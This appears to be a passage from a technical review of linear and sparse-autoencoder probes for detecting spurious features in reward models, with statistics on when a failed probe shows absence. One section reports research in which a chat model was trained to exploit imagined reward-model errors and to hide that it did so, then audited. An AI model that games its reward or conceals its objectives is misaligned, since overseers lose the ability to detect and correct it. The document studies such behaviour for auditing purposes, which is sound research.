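| Logistic regression | 64 | 75 | 68 |
| Difference of means | 72 | 64 | 69 |
| Discriminant analysis | 60 | 63 | 60 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 73 | 78 | 75 |
| Difference of means, contrast pairs | 79 | 65 | 72 |
| PCA, contrast pairs, no labels | 67 | 51 | 54 |

Without contrast pairs, the difference of means still beat logistic regression on all five arithmetic tasks, but lost to it on the other four tasks. The first version's conclusion was therefore reasonable for its data but didn't extend to other kinds of question. Across all tasks, the two methods perform almost equally well, and switching to contrast pairs helps more than switching methods.

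The difference of means kept its advantage in interventions. Mallen and colleagues reflected activations to the other side of the average along each probe's direction w:

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

Here μ is the average activation, so the formula subtracts twice the activation's deviation from μ along w. Reflecting along the difference of means changed the models' answers much more than reflecting along the directions from logistic regression or discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar gap when they added directions to the models' activations on true and false statements.

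### Inserted words and opinions

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to find the truth without any labels. It takes two versions of each question, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and subtracts from each activation the average for its ending. It then fits a linear probe p that minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. The hope behind CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

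Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both conditions. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term becomes [h(q) − h(q)]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The resulting classifier predicts h(q), whether h stands for the truth or for whether the question contains the letter z. This doesn't mean that a linear probe can express such a classifier or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

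Researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews followed by a claim about whether the review was positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other methods that use no labels classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. The other two methods, PCA and clustering, separated the prompts by the inserted word instead. CCS's results varied with the random starting point, and many of its probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

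This is surprising at first, because both versions of a question contain the same inserted word. Subtracting one version from the other should cancel it, as it can cancel a trigger shared by two answers in a poisoned reward model. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can survive. Let t be +1 for the version ending in "positive" and −1 for the one ending in "negative", d be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one. The claim is true when s and t match. Suppose the activation is

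t·a + d·b + (d·t)·c + (s·t)·e

where a, b, c and e are vectors. Subtracting the second version from the first gives 2a + 2d·c + 2s·e. The term with b cancels, and subtracting the averages removes 2a. What remains varies along c with the inserted word and along e with the review. PCA picks whichever is longer, assuming that the two are at right angles. The word gets through because the model stores its product with the label, the same kind of combination that causes the XOR problem.

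Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and stated, at random, that she thought this one was positive or negative. The methods without labels predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In another model, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. The paper acknowledges that the probes may not represent Alice's belief, since a feature for whether two words in the prompt match would give the same results.

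In a subtler test, the prompt only showed that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies but still classified examples on other topics well. PCA and clustering mostly still predicted the correct answers.

### Do labels or better prompts avoid the problem?

Logistic regression, which is trained with labels, worked well in all of these experiments because the inserted words were unrelated to the labels. Laurito and colleagues repeated two of the tests on Mistral-7B and measured how much of the gap between unsupervised probes and logistic regression they could close without labels. They grouped questions with similar activations and subtracted each group's average activation from its members' activations.

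| Method | Accuracy with random words | Accuracy with Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS, averages by group | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA, averages by group | 0.81 | 0.69 |

In the equation above, if the groups match the inserted words, each group's average difference is 2a + 2d·c, and subtracting it leaves only the term for the review. This is the same idea as computing a direction separately in each stratum, except that the algorithm has to find the strata. If it instead grouped the prompts by the tone of the review, it would subtract the signal the researcher wanted. Laurito and colleagues mention this risk in general terms but didn't see it happen.

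Their results also suggest that the original findings were somewhat too pessimistic. Alice's stated opinion interfered with CCS less than in the earlier work, and her dislike of companies didn't interfere at all on the three models they tried.

A better prompt can also make probes more accurate. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues got more accurate probes from Chinchilla by telling it to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. Laurito and colleagues saw a similar gain on another dataset, where the accuracy of PCA rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with every prompt. But labels are needed to tell which prompt gives the most accurate probe.

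Labels may not be enough if they exist only for easy questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels alongside a probe trained on simple comparisons between numbers. In one test, they paired each maths question with one correct and one incorrect solution, then changed one of the two at random. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with the changed solution. Most lost under five points when the change was extra punctuation, and under two when it was a change of tense.

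In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. All the methods except combinations of many PCA probes matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The probe trained on number comparisons had correct labels, but its training data had no examples that separated correctness from political leaning.

Canavan and colleagues also made one class rare, as it would be if few answers contained a fault. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training data were safe, no method trained on them detected malicious commands with an AUC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

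The worst case is largely avoidable for known biases in reward models. Researchers can label answers by counting their words or asterisks, and can add a stock phrase to hard and easy answers alike. When nobody knows what the bias is, there are no labels, and a method that works without them may return the most prominent feature of the answers, such as their language or subject, whether or not it affects the reward.

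### A policy trained to exploit imagined reward-model errors

In Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective audit, researchers planted an objective in a chat model rather than in a reward model. They gave the chat model false beliefs about what reward models prefer and trained it to act on those beliefs while hiding that it did. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so no reward model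 with these preferences existed. A classifier counted how many of the supposed preferences each answer satisfied, and the pairs set high-scoring answers against low-scoring ones. Finally, they trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

The preference pairs covered 46 of the errors and left out five. The remaining one is presumably the supposed penalty for admitting flaws in training, which the last stage targeted. DPO also made the model exploit the five omitted errors more often, though it had only read about them. Fine-tuning on good examples alone didn't generalise this way. The DPO result is fair evidence that the model had linked the errors together rather than just learned 46 separate habits.

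Three of the four teams in the original audit found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of models for testing such audits. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes inspecting sparse-autoencoder features as one of several techniques the teams used. A linear probe is less suited to finding a hidden objective because someone has to suspect a feature before they can label examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder supplies candidates to inspect. However, the autoencoder in the original audit had been trained on the synthetic documents, which made it more likely to contain a feature for what the researchers had planted.

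Some prompts also led the original model to reveal information about reward-model biases in its text. Asking it to write the user's side of a conversation worked in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person description of an assistant worked in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replicated model after its last stage of training.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tried a public sparse autoencoder that hadn't been trained on the documents. They summed each feature's activation on the token that marks the assistant's turn and looked through the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active where the model quoted populations in brackets, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also on the documents about reward-model errors. In the original Llama model, the same feature is active on technical text, including text about chemistry and machine learning.

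The evidence that a single feature represents so many different habits is thin, though such a feature would be a notable discovery. The researchers knew the secret when they chose the feature, and they don't report suppressing it to see whether the habits stopped. They also say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an audit team.

An independent analysis of the released model tracked four other features across the three stages. It compared pairs of answers, one concealing the objective and the other confessing it, by subtracting each feature's average activation on the confessions from its average on the concealing answers.

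| Feature | After the documents | After DPO | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 53054, friendly deflection | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| 6725, stock self-description | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 57634 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

The two deflection features separate the answers only after the last stage. A detector built from them would therefore have found nothing in the earlier versions, which already held the false beliefs and, after DPO, acted on them. But these features were chosen because they differed in the finished model, and the pairs came from the last stage's training data, both of which make a difference at that stage more likely. The features also relate to concealment rather than to the beliefs about reward models.

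The same analysis tested whether the model responds specifically to reward models' preferences. Its prompts attributed preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The answers complied 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. This doesn't settle the question, because the test had no condition without a stated preference. With five preferences, a crude compliance check that almost always passed on four and failed on the fifth would also give about 80% for all three groups.

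### An earlier attempt to read feedback from activations

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, had already tried to recover a known reward from the activations of the policies trained on it. They rewarded three small language models for positive words, using a published list in which people had rated words from −4 to +4. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, limited to between −10 and +10. Because they knew every word's rating, they could compare it with what a probe recovered.

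They selected the five feed-forward layers that training had changed most, passed their activations through sparse autoencoders, and joined the results. The probe learned to predict a distance between activations rather than the ratings themselves. For a sentence such as "That movie was great", this was the distance between the activations for "great" and for a neutral word such as "okay", made positive for positive words and negative for negative ones. They hoped this distance would reflect how strongly the model had learned to favour the word.

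The probe's predictions barely correlated with the ratings: the rank correlations were 0.042, 0.093 and 0.023, and only the second was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.093 means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. It got the sign right much more often, for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. Marks and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned the finer ratings. Equally, the probe may have failed to recover what the models learned, or the distance between activations may be a poor measure of it.

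Simpler probes, which only had to tell rewarded from unrewarded text, did far better. The researchers trained four models with DPO to be helpful and harmless, and separately trained them to be toxic. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate in every case. But the second task rewarded toxic text, so its labels were essentially those of the first task reversed. A probe that simply recognised toxic language would do equally well on both tasks without detecting anything about the feedback.

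Probing the same models before training would have shown how much of this accuracy came from the feedback. The paper's baseline for the word ratings was a regression with random weights, which tests whether the probe learned anything but not whether the model did. Switching off the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task gave a more useful result. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. At least some of these features seem to have contributed slightly to the rewarded behaviour.

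### Supervision, layer and method

Labels helped in the quirky models even though they covered only Alice's easy questions. The methods without labels could also train on Bob's hard questions, but training on all the questions reduced the share of the gap they recovered on those same hard questions, from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for PCA. If labels are scarce, a probe trained on a small set of trustworthy labels will probably work better than one trained on a large unlabelled set.

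The labelled examples still need variety. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on other kinds of truth and lying. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually ranked them backwards. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. Probes also transferred between ordinary statements and sycophantic lies much better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that later training moved the two directions apart. A truth direction from the original language model may therefore work poorly in a reward model trained from it.

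Truth and the model's output were perfectly correlated on Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on them could learn either feature, and which one it learned depended partly on the layer. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers usually still tracked the truth when applied to Bob's prompts, but some in later layers tracked the model's output instead. Those later probes had learned the output feature even though the truth could still be decoded. At the last layer, a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts reached an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice.

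They recommend the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of the best layer's advantage. If the best AUC is 0.95, the earliest layer with an AUC of about 0.93 qualifies. In a reward model, a late probe might learn the reward itself instead of the feature. Researchers can't follow this rule if they need to compare the probe's direction directly with w_r, which is possible only at the last layer. They can instead include examples in which the feature and the reward disagree, such as hedged answers that score well and direct answers that score badly.

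No method was best in every case, and the results depended on how researchers planted the feature. In most of the quirky models, they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). When they trained all the weights instead, the share of the gap recovered fell from 68% to 57% for the difference of means and from 68% to 63% for logistic regression. Varying the prompt wording had a larger effect on methods that don't use labels. In Mistral-7B, it reduced CCS from 67% to about zero but left the difference of means at 74%.

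*The Model Organism Lottery* found the same dependence with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles' success varied substantially with the method used to plant the habits, even when the habits were equally strong in the models' behaviour. A probe that finds a preference for a stock phrase in one reward model may therefore miss the same preference in a model trained another way, so a fair test would plant the preference by several methods.

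## What does a failed probe show?

Suppose a researcher probes a reward model for hedging and gets an AUC of 0.53. The model may not encode hedging, but the probe could also have failed for three other reasons. The sample may contain too few answers that hedge. The model may encode hedging in a way that no single direction can capture. Or the information may be at a different layer or token from the one the researcher chose.

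| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too rare in the sample | Probe new answers that all clearly have the feature or clearly lack it | The AUC rises sharply |
| Encoded non-linearly | Fit a small non-linear probe, or separate linear probes within subgroups | The new probe succeeds on held-out answers |
| Wrong layer or token | Repeat the probe at other layers and tokens | The probe succeeds elsewhere |
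| Absent | Run all of these tests with enough data | Every result stays near chance |

A researcher can infer that a feature is absent only after ruling out other explanations for the failed probe, and only for effects large enough for the tests to detect. *Excess Separability* therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence.

Kumar and colleagues probed representations that lacked a concept entirely. Accuracy was near 50% only when the concept was uncorrelated with everything else the representation contained. Otherwise the probe used the correlated feature and scored higher. If the hedged answers in a sample are also much longer, a probe that scores 0.53 has failed to detect length too, so the sample or the code is probably at fault.

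The other check uses the reward head. The reward is a linear projection of the final activation, so the best linear probe on that activation must separate hedged from direct answers at least as well as the reward does. If the hedged answer gets the lower reward in 70% of random pairs of one hedged and one direct answer, then the reward head's weight vector w_r, with its sign reversed, has an AUC of 0.70. A probe that scores 0.53 on the same answers has therefore missed a direction that separates them better.

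### How rarity limits the AUC

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) works out how much a feature's rarity alone can lower a probe's score. The paper studies social bias in ordinary language models, using probes that distinguish, for example, sentences about men from sentences about women. Such probes are nearly perfect on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". But most sentences in ordinary text don't mention gender, so a probe can only guess their class.

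In their theory, a share α of the texts in each class contains a marker such as "man" or "woman". The activations of the marked texts form two normally distributed clusters, one per class. The separation s is the distance between the cluster centres along the best direction, in standard deviations. The remaining texts are neutral, have random labels, and form a third cluster halfway between the other two.

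The AUC compares one random text from each class, so it depends on how many of the two contain a marker. If both do, their average scores differ by s. If only one does, they differ by s/2, because the neutral cluster lies in the middle. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Chance of correct order | For α = 0.3 and s = 3 |
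|---|---|---|---|
| Both marked | α² | Φ(s/√2) | 9% of pairs, 98.3% correct |
| One marked | 2α(1 − α) | Φ(s/(2√2)) | 42% of pairs, 85.6% correct |
| Neither marked | (1 − α)² | 1/2 | 49% of pairs, 50% correct |

Multiplying each share by its chance of success and adding the results gives what Hai and Li call the purity law:

best AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

For α = 0.3 and s = 3, the AUC is 0.69, compared with 0.98 if every text had a marker. Moving the clusters further apart raises the AUC only slightly. Even with perfect separation, the 49% of pairs without a marker are still ranked correctly only half the time, so the AUC can't exceed 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Under the theory's assumptions, this limit also applies to non-linear probes.

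### How much data does a null result need?

Even if a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUC on a finite test set will rarely be exactly 0.5. With n test texts split evenly between the classes, the standard deviation of this AUC is about 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 texts. To limit false positives to 5%, a researcher would claim a detection only if the AUC is at least 0.555, which is 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. A probe whose true AUC is 0.555 would reach this threshold only half the time. To reach it 80% of the time, a probe needs a true AUC of about 0.583.

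Hai and Li combine this requirement with the purity law to estimate the smallest share of marked texts that a test can reliably detect:

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n)

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false positive rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect). For n = 300 and s = 3, the formula gives a detectable share of 0.10. If fewer than a tenth of the texts contain a marker, a null result from this test provides little information about the model. Halving the detectable share takes four times as many texts.

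The formula is an approximation for weak signals. Solving the exact condition gives 0.12 instead of 0.10, and the error grows with s. For s = 10 the formula gives 0.03, but the true threshold can't fall below about 0.09 with 300 texts, because the pairs without a marker stay uninformative.

These thresholds are for a single test set not used in training. Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead, which divides the data into parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the others. When Hai and Li cross-validated on pure noise, a nominal 5% test gave false positives 7% to 11% of the time. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as independent experiments raised the rate to between 22% and 37%. They correct for this by multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4, which roughly doubles the data required. In the example, this correction raises the threshold from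 0.12 to 0.17.

Before probing, researchers should choose the smallest separation of interest and calculate the sample size needed to detect it. If the sample is smaller than that, they should report that the test was underpowered. If it is large enough and the probe fails, they can report that there is no linear signal of at least the chosen size at that layer and token.

### How well did the theory predict real models?

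Hai and Li tested the theory on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with separate probes for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, the probes reached an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, with estimated separations from 8 to 40. With markers in 30% of 300 sentences, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted maximum of 0.755. Across nine values of α, the predictions had an average error of 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst.

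The agreement is good, but the test was fairly easy. Above s = 6.6, the purity law depends almost entirely on α, so the estimated separations hardly affected the predictions. The researchers also created the dilution themselves by adding neutral sentences with random labels. The results provide little evidence about moderate separations, which may be more typical of natural text. When a language model paraphrased the template sentences, the separations fell by about half or more, and the separation for gender in Qwen fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

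Synthetic data cover this range better. When the best direction was known, the purity law was accurate to within 0.006. Probes that had to learn the direction needed about 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share of marked texts to detect the signal. If that factor also held in the example with 300 texts, the threshold would rise from 12% to about 24% to 30%.

The theory assumes normal clusters with equal covariance and a neutral cluster exactly halfway between the other two. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the centre of the neutral cluster was between the class centres, though often some way from the middle. The neutral sentences also weren't entirely neutral, since a gender probe trained on marked sentences could tell those about stereotypically male jobs from those about stereotypically female jobs, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.87. Random labels prevented this from affecting the main results, but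 in natural data it could keep the AUC well above 0.5 even when explicit markers are rare.

### A spurious feature in a tenth of the answers

Suppose a researcher asks a language model for 150 cautious and 150 confident answers, but only a tenth of the answers in each group contain wording that shows the difference. If s is 3, the purity law limits the AUC to 0.57. Reaching 80% power would take about 440 test answers, or about 850 with cross-validation. An AUC of 0.53 on 300 answers would therefore not justify concluding that the reward model doesn't encode hedging.

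Many spurious features have no opposite. A stock phrase, for example, is either there or not. Suppose a tenth of the chosen answers contain it and none of the rejected ones do, and the researcher trains a probe to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. If the answers don't differ in any other way, the same reasoning gives a maximum AUC of

αΦ(s/√2) + (1 − α)/2

where s is now the shift caused by the phrase. For α = 0.1 and s = 3, this is 0.548, and a reliable test needs about 880 answers.

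Changing the labels takes much less work than collecting more answers. If the researcher labels answers by whether they contain the phrase instead of whether annotators chose them, the maximum AUC returns to 0.98. The phrase is as rare as before, but the labels no longer mix answers that have it with answers that don't. Its rarity now matters only because it leaves few positive examples. With 30 positives among 300 answers, the AUC's standard deviation under chance is 0.056 instead of 0.033, and the probe has less to learn from. Adding the phrase to half the answers would solve both problems.

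Hai and Li didn't test any reward models, and several parts of the theory may not carry over. They averaged activations over all tokens, but reward-model probes usually use only the last token's activations. The separation there could be much smaller for a phrase near the start of an answer. Preference training could also change the separation in either direction. Length varies continuously, so it has no neutral cluster. For reward models, the threshold is probably more useful for showing that a sample is too small than for showing that it is large enough.

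### Looking in the wrong place

A model that processes text from left to right can't encode a phrase before reaching it. *Monkey Jump* (2026) compared probes at several positions in texts of at least 30 tokens. In layer 23, probe accuracy on its classification tasks was 47% to 57% at the thirtieth token from the end and 82% to 90% at the last token.

Averaging over the tokens includes every position but can dilute a brief signal, since a six-token phrase is only 2% of a 300-token answer. Taking the maximum of each coordinate preserves brief signals but is more sensitive to outliers. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content. It therefore makes sense to try more than one method before concluding that a feature is absent.

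The choice of layer also affects how well a probe does. Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT on data where 30% of the sentences had markers, and the last layer was never the best. Switching from the last layer to the best one raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. In five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second, probably because particular words signalled the feature.

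Information can also be lost before the last layer. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for the spatial relation described in a caption. On the paper's measure of readable information, a non-linear probe scored 0.214 at an early layer and 0.086 at the last layer. A linear probe scored 0.066 at the last layer, and a linear classifier that used only the caption's words scored 0.359. The non-linear probe did only slightly better than the linear probe at the last layer, which suggests that the final activation had lost most of the information rather than storing it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

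If a reward model lost all information about hedging by its final activation, that would be an important finding. The head computes the reward from that activation alone, so hedging couldn't affect the reward. A failed probe at an earlier layer doesn't support this conclusion, because the information may be stored at another token and reach the final activation later.

When researchers search many places, some probes will succeed by luck. In Hai and Li's experiments on noise, sets of 24 uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 83% to 95% of the time. A researcher who finds a promising layer should confirm it on new answers. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) instead estimates how small changes at each layer affect the last layer, and uses this to predict without labels where a probe will work.

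### A feature that only a non-linear probe found

A linear probe can miss information that a non-linear probe finds, as happened with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model to predict legal moves, then probed it for whether each square was empty, black or white. At the seventh layer, the linear probe was wrong 22.2% of the time, while a non-linear probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained version of the model, the error rates were 28.7% and 26.2%, so the non-linear probe's extra flexibility alone couldn't explain its success.

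In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the representation is linear when the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This explains why the first linear probe failed. Black plays on odd turns, so a black piece is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. If the model stores ownership along one direction, black pieces lie at one end of it on odd turns and at the other end on even turns, and the two roughly cancel over a whole game.

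Colour is therefore an XOR of ownership and turn, and no linear probe can compute an XOR from two separately stored features. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tested this with two random features embedded in 64 dimensions. A linear probe was 50.1% accurate at predicting whether the two features matched, while a quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates, was 100% accurate.

A reward model might likewise encode whether hedging suits the question, rather than hedging itself. A linear probe for hedging could then fail on a mix of easy and hard questions, while separate linear probes for each kind succeed. Splitting the data this way is worth trying before using a more flexible probe, because it also shows what the first probe mislabelled. The near-chance result for the planted trigger may have a similar cause, although the way the activations were processed could also explain it.

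Relabelling won't fix every failed probe. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small networks that store several items of a sequence in the same space at different orders of magnitude, so any one direction mixes several items. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares probes for predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would answer correctly after extended reasoning. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.64, and a small neural network had 0.76. The two kinds of probe did about equally well at predicting how difficult people find a question.

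### Why a stronger probe is weaker evidence

A more flexible probe is less likely to miss a feature, but its success is weaker evidence that the model represents it. Activations often preserve most of the text, and Hewitt and Liang point out that if activations preserve all of it, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task. Such a probe could reconstruct an answer and count the words itself, even if the model never represented length.

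Their test with arbitrary word tags, described earlier, measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Shrinking the neural network probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech but lowered its accuracy on arbitrary tags from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, didn't reliably do this.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that even a linear probe can succeed on a random network with enough features. In a simulation, about 100 random features were enough to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly. The hidden variables explained only about 20% of the variation in a wide random network's features, compared with 99% in a trained one.

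A quadratic probe is a reasonable next step when a linear one fails, but the full version is very large. For a reward model with 4,096-dimensional activations, it has about 8.4 million coefficients. A rank-one version multiplies just two linear projections and adds a linear term:

score = (v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + u·h + c

This takes about 12,000 coefficients. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* compared the full quadratic and rank-one versions at detecting whether a subject and verb agree in number. The input was 60 scores, from 30 linear probes applied to each of the two words, rather than raw activations. In the largest model tested, the AUC was 0.755 for a linear classifier, 0.872 for the full quadratic version and 0.955 for the rank-one version. The full version fitted its training data almost perfectly, which suggests that it overfitted.

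A more flexible probe can also be less accurate. Across 72 combinations of model, attribute and α, Hai and Li found that a small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in AUC only four times, and its median result was 0.015 lower. If a non-linear probe wins, the researcher should check that the difference isn't due to chance. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the non-linear probe is right on 30 examples and only the linear probe is right on 15, the statistic is (30 − 15)²/(30 + 15) = 5, above the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level.

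These tests could help explain one of the low scores in reward models. Fein and colleagues probed five models for whether an answer agreed with a right or a wrong claim, and in one model the AUC was only 0.491. They suggest that a single direction can't capture some biases, but all their probes read the last token at the last layer. A small non-linear probe at the same token and layer would test their explanation, while a linear probe at a middle layer would show whether the model had encoded that the claim was wrong and later lost that information.

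## When does a probe tell more than other methods?

A linear probe can find only a feature that someone has already identified, because the researcher needs labelled examples to compute the feature's direction. Length and hedging are obvious candidates, but few people would think to probe for extra spaces between words, even though a leading reward model gives many answers higher scores when they contain them.

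Three other ways of looking for spurious features differ in what the researcher needs beforehand and in what they cost.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Main cost | Result when the answer was known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A named feature and labelled examples | Little beyond running the model | AUC of 0.593 for a planted trigger, on activations processed in a way that could hide it |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary that fits the model, and labels or time to inspect it | Training the autoencoder, unless a public one fits | AUC of 0.982 for the same trigger, using labelled examples |
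| Search by a language model | Prompts and access to the scores | Calls to the models that propose, rewrite and judge | Proposed artificially added preferences, most often when a middling share of answers had the feature |
| Check on the text | A feature that a rule can express | Almost nothing | Caught every use of a planted loophole |

The last column combines different models and tests, so it doesn't rank the methods.

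### Choosing sparse features with contrast pairs

A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate features without labels, but someone still has to choose among them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, made that choice with the same kind of data that a difference of means requires. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, the notation for bold type, lists and headings, and then removed the markup without changing the words. For each feature j, the researchers averaged its activation over an answer's tokens and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They ranked the features by

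score_j = μ_j / (σ_j² + ε)

where μ_j is the mean difference over the pairs, σ_j² is its variance, and ε is a small constant. Both μ_j and σ_j² are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature ranks high if it responds to Markdown strongly and by a similar amount in every pair. Sun and colleagues took the ten best of about 1.3 million features in the first ten layers, set them to zero, and let the reward model compute its score from the autoencoder's reconstruction.

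They tested this on RM-Bench with six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark's Hard pairs set a plain correct answer against a formatted incorrect one, and its Easy pairs do the reverse. Both answers in a Normal pair have the same format. Suppressing the ten features raised average accuracy on Hard pairs from 46.2% to 53.5%, but lowered it from 88.1% to 83.0% on Easy pairs and by one point on Normal pairs. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, a rough measure of how much format affects the models' choices, shrank by about 30%. Accuracy over all three splits rose by less than half a point.

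Selecting features well enough to correct the bias probably takes several hundred pairs. With 50, only three of the ten chosen features matched the default set, and the Skywork model lost 4.6 points on Normal pairs. With 100, which Sun and colleagues consider enough, the intervention no longer did harm, but Hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. It rose by 9.2 points with 500 pairs and by 6.8 with 1,000.

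*SteerRM* also compares sparse features with a difference of means, which did very badly, with overall accuracy falling to between 48% and 60% in the six models. Sun and colleagues therefore called sparse features a prerequisite for effective debiasing. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because they subtracted the direction instead of projecting it out. Every answer lost the full average difference, even if it had no formatting to remove. The subtractions also accumulated, because each one carries over to the next target layer, where the method subtracts a similar vector again.

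The Skywork results look like an overshoot. Accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 88.9% to 20.8% while accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, so the model now strongly preferred plain answers. It also became worse at judging content, with accuracy on Normal pairs falling to 54.0%. When Fein and colleagues projected out directions for other biases at the last layer, accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only slightly.

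*SteerRM* comes closest to a test with a known answer in its politeness experiment. GPT-4.1 mini added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 maths and coding pairs, which lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing features chosen from polite and neutral pairs raised it to 66.0%, a net gain of ten pairs. Running the same intervention on the unaltered answers would show whether it had removed the effect of politeness or had slightly improved the model's accuracy on these questions in general.

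Automatic descriptions would have been a poor way to find the formatting features. One selected feature is described as "references to data structures and functions used in programming", but in the examples it responds to the asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis. Someone searching the dictionary for signs of a formatting bias would probably have skipped it. Automatic descriptions caused similar trouble in *AxBench*.

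A researcher following this recipe therefore has to name the feature, as with a probe, and also needs an autoencoder that works on the reward model. Sun and colleagues used public autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, which reconstructed the reward models' activations badly beyond the first ten layers. Most of the Markdown features they found were in layers 1 to 3, but they couldn't have found any in the upper two-thirds of the network.

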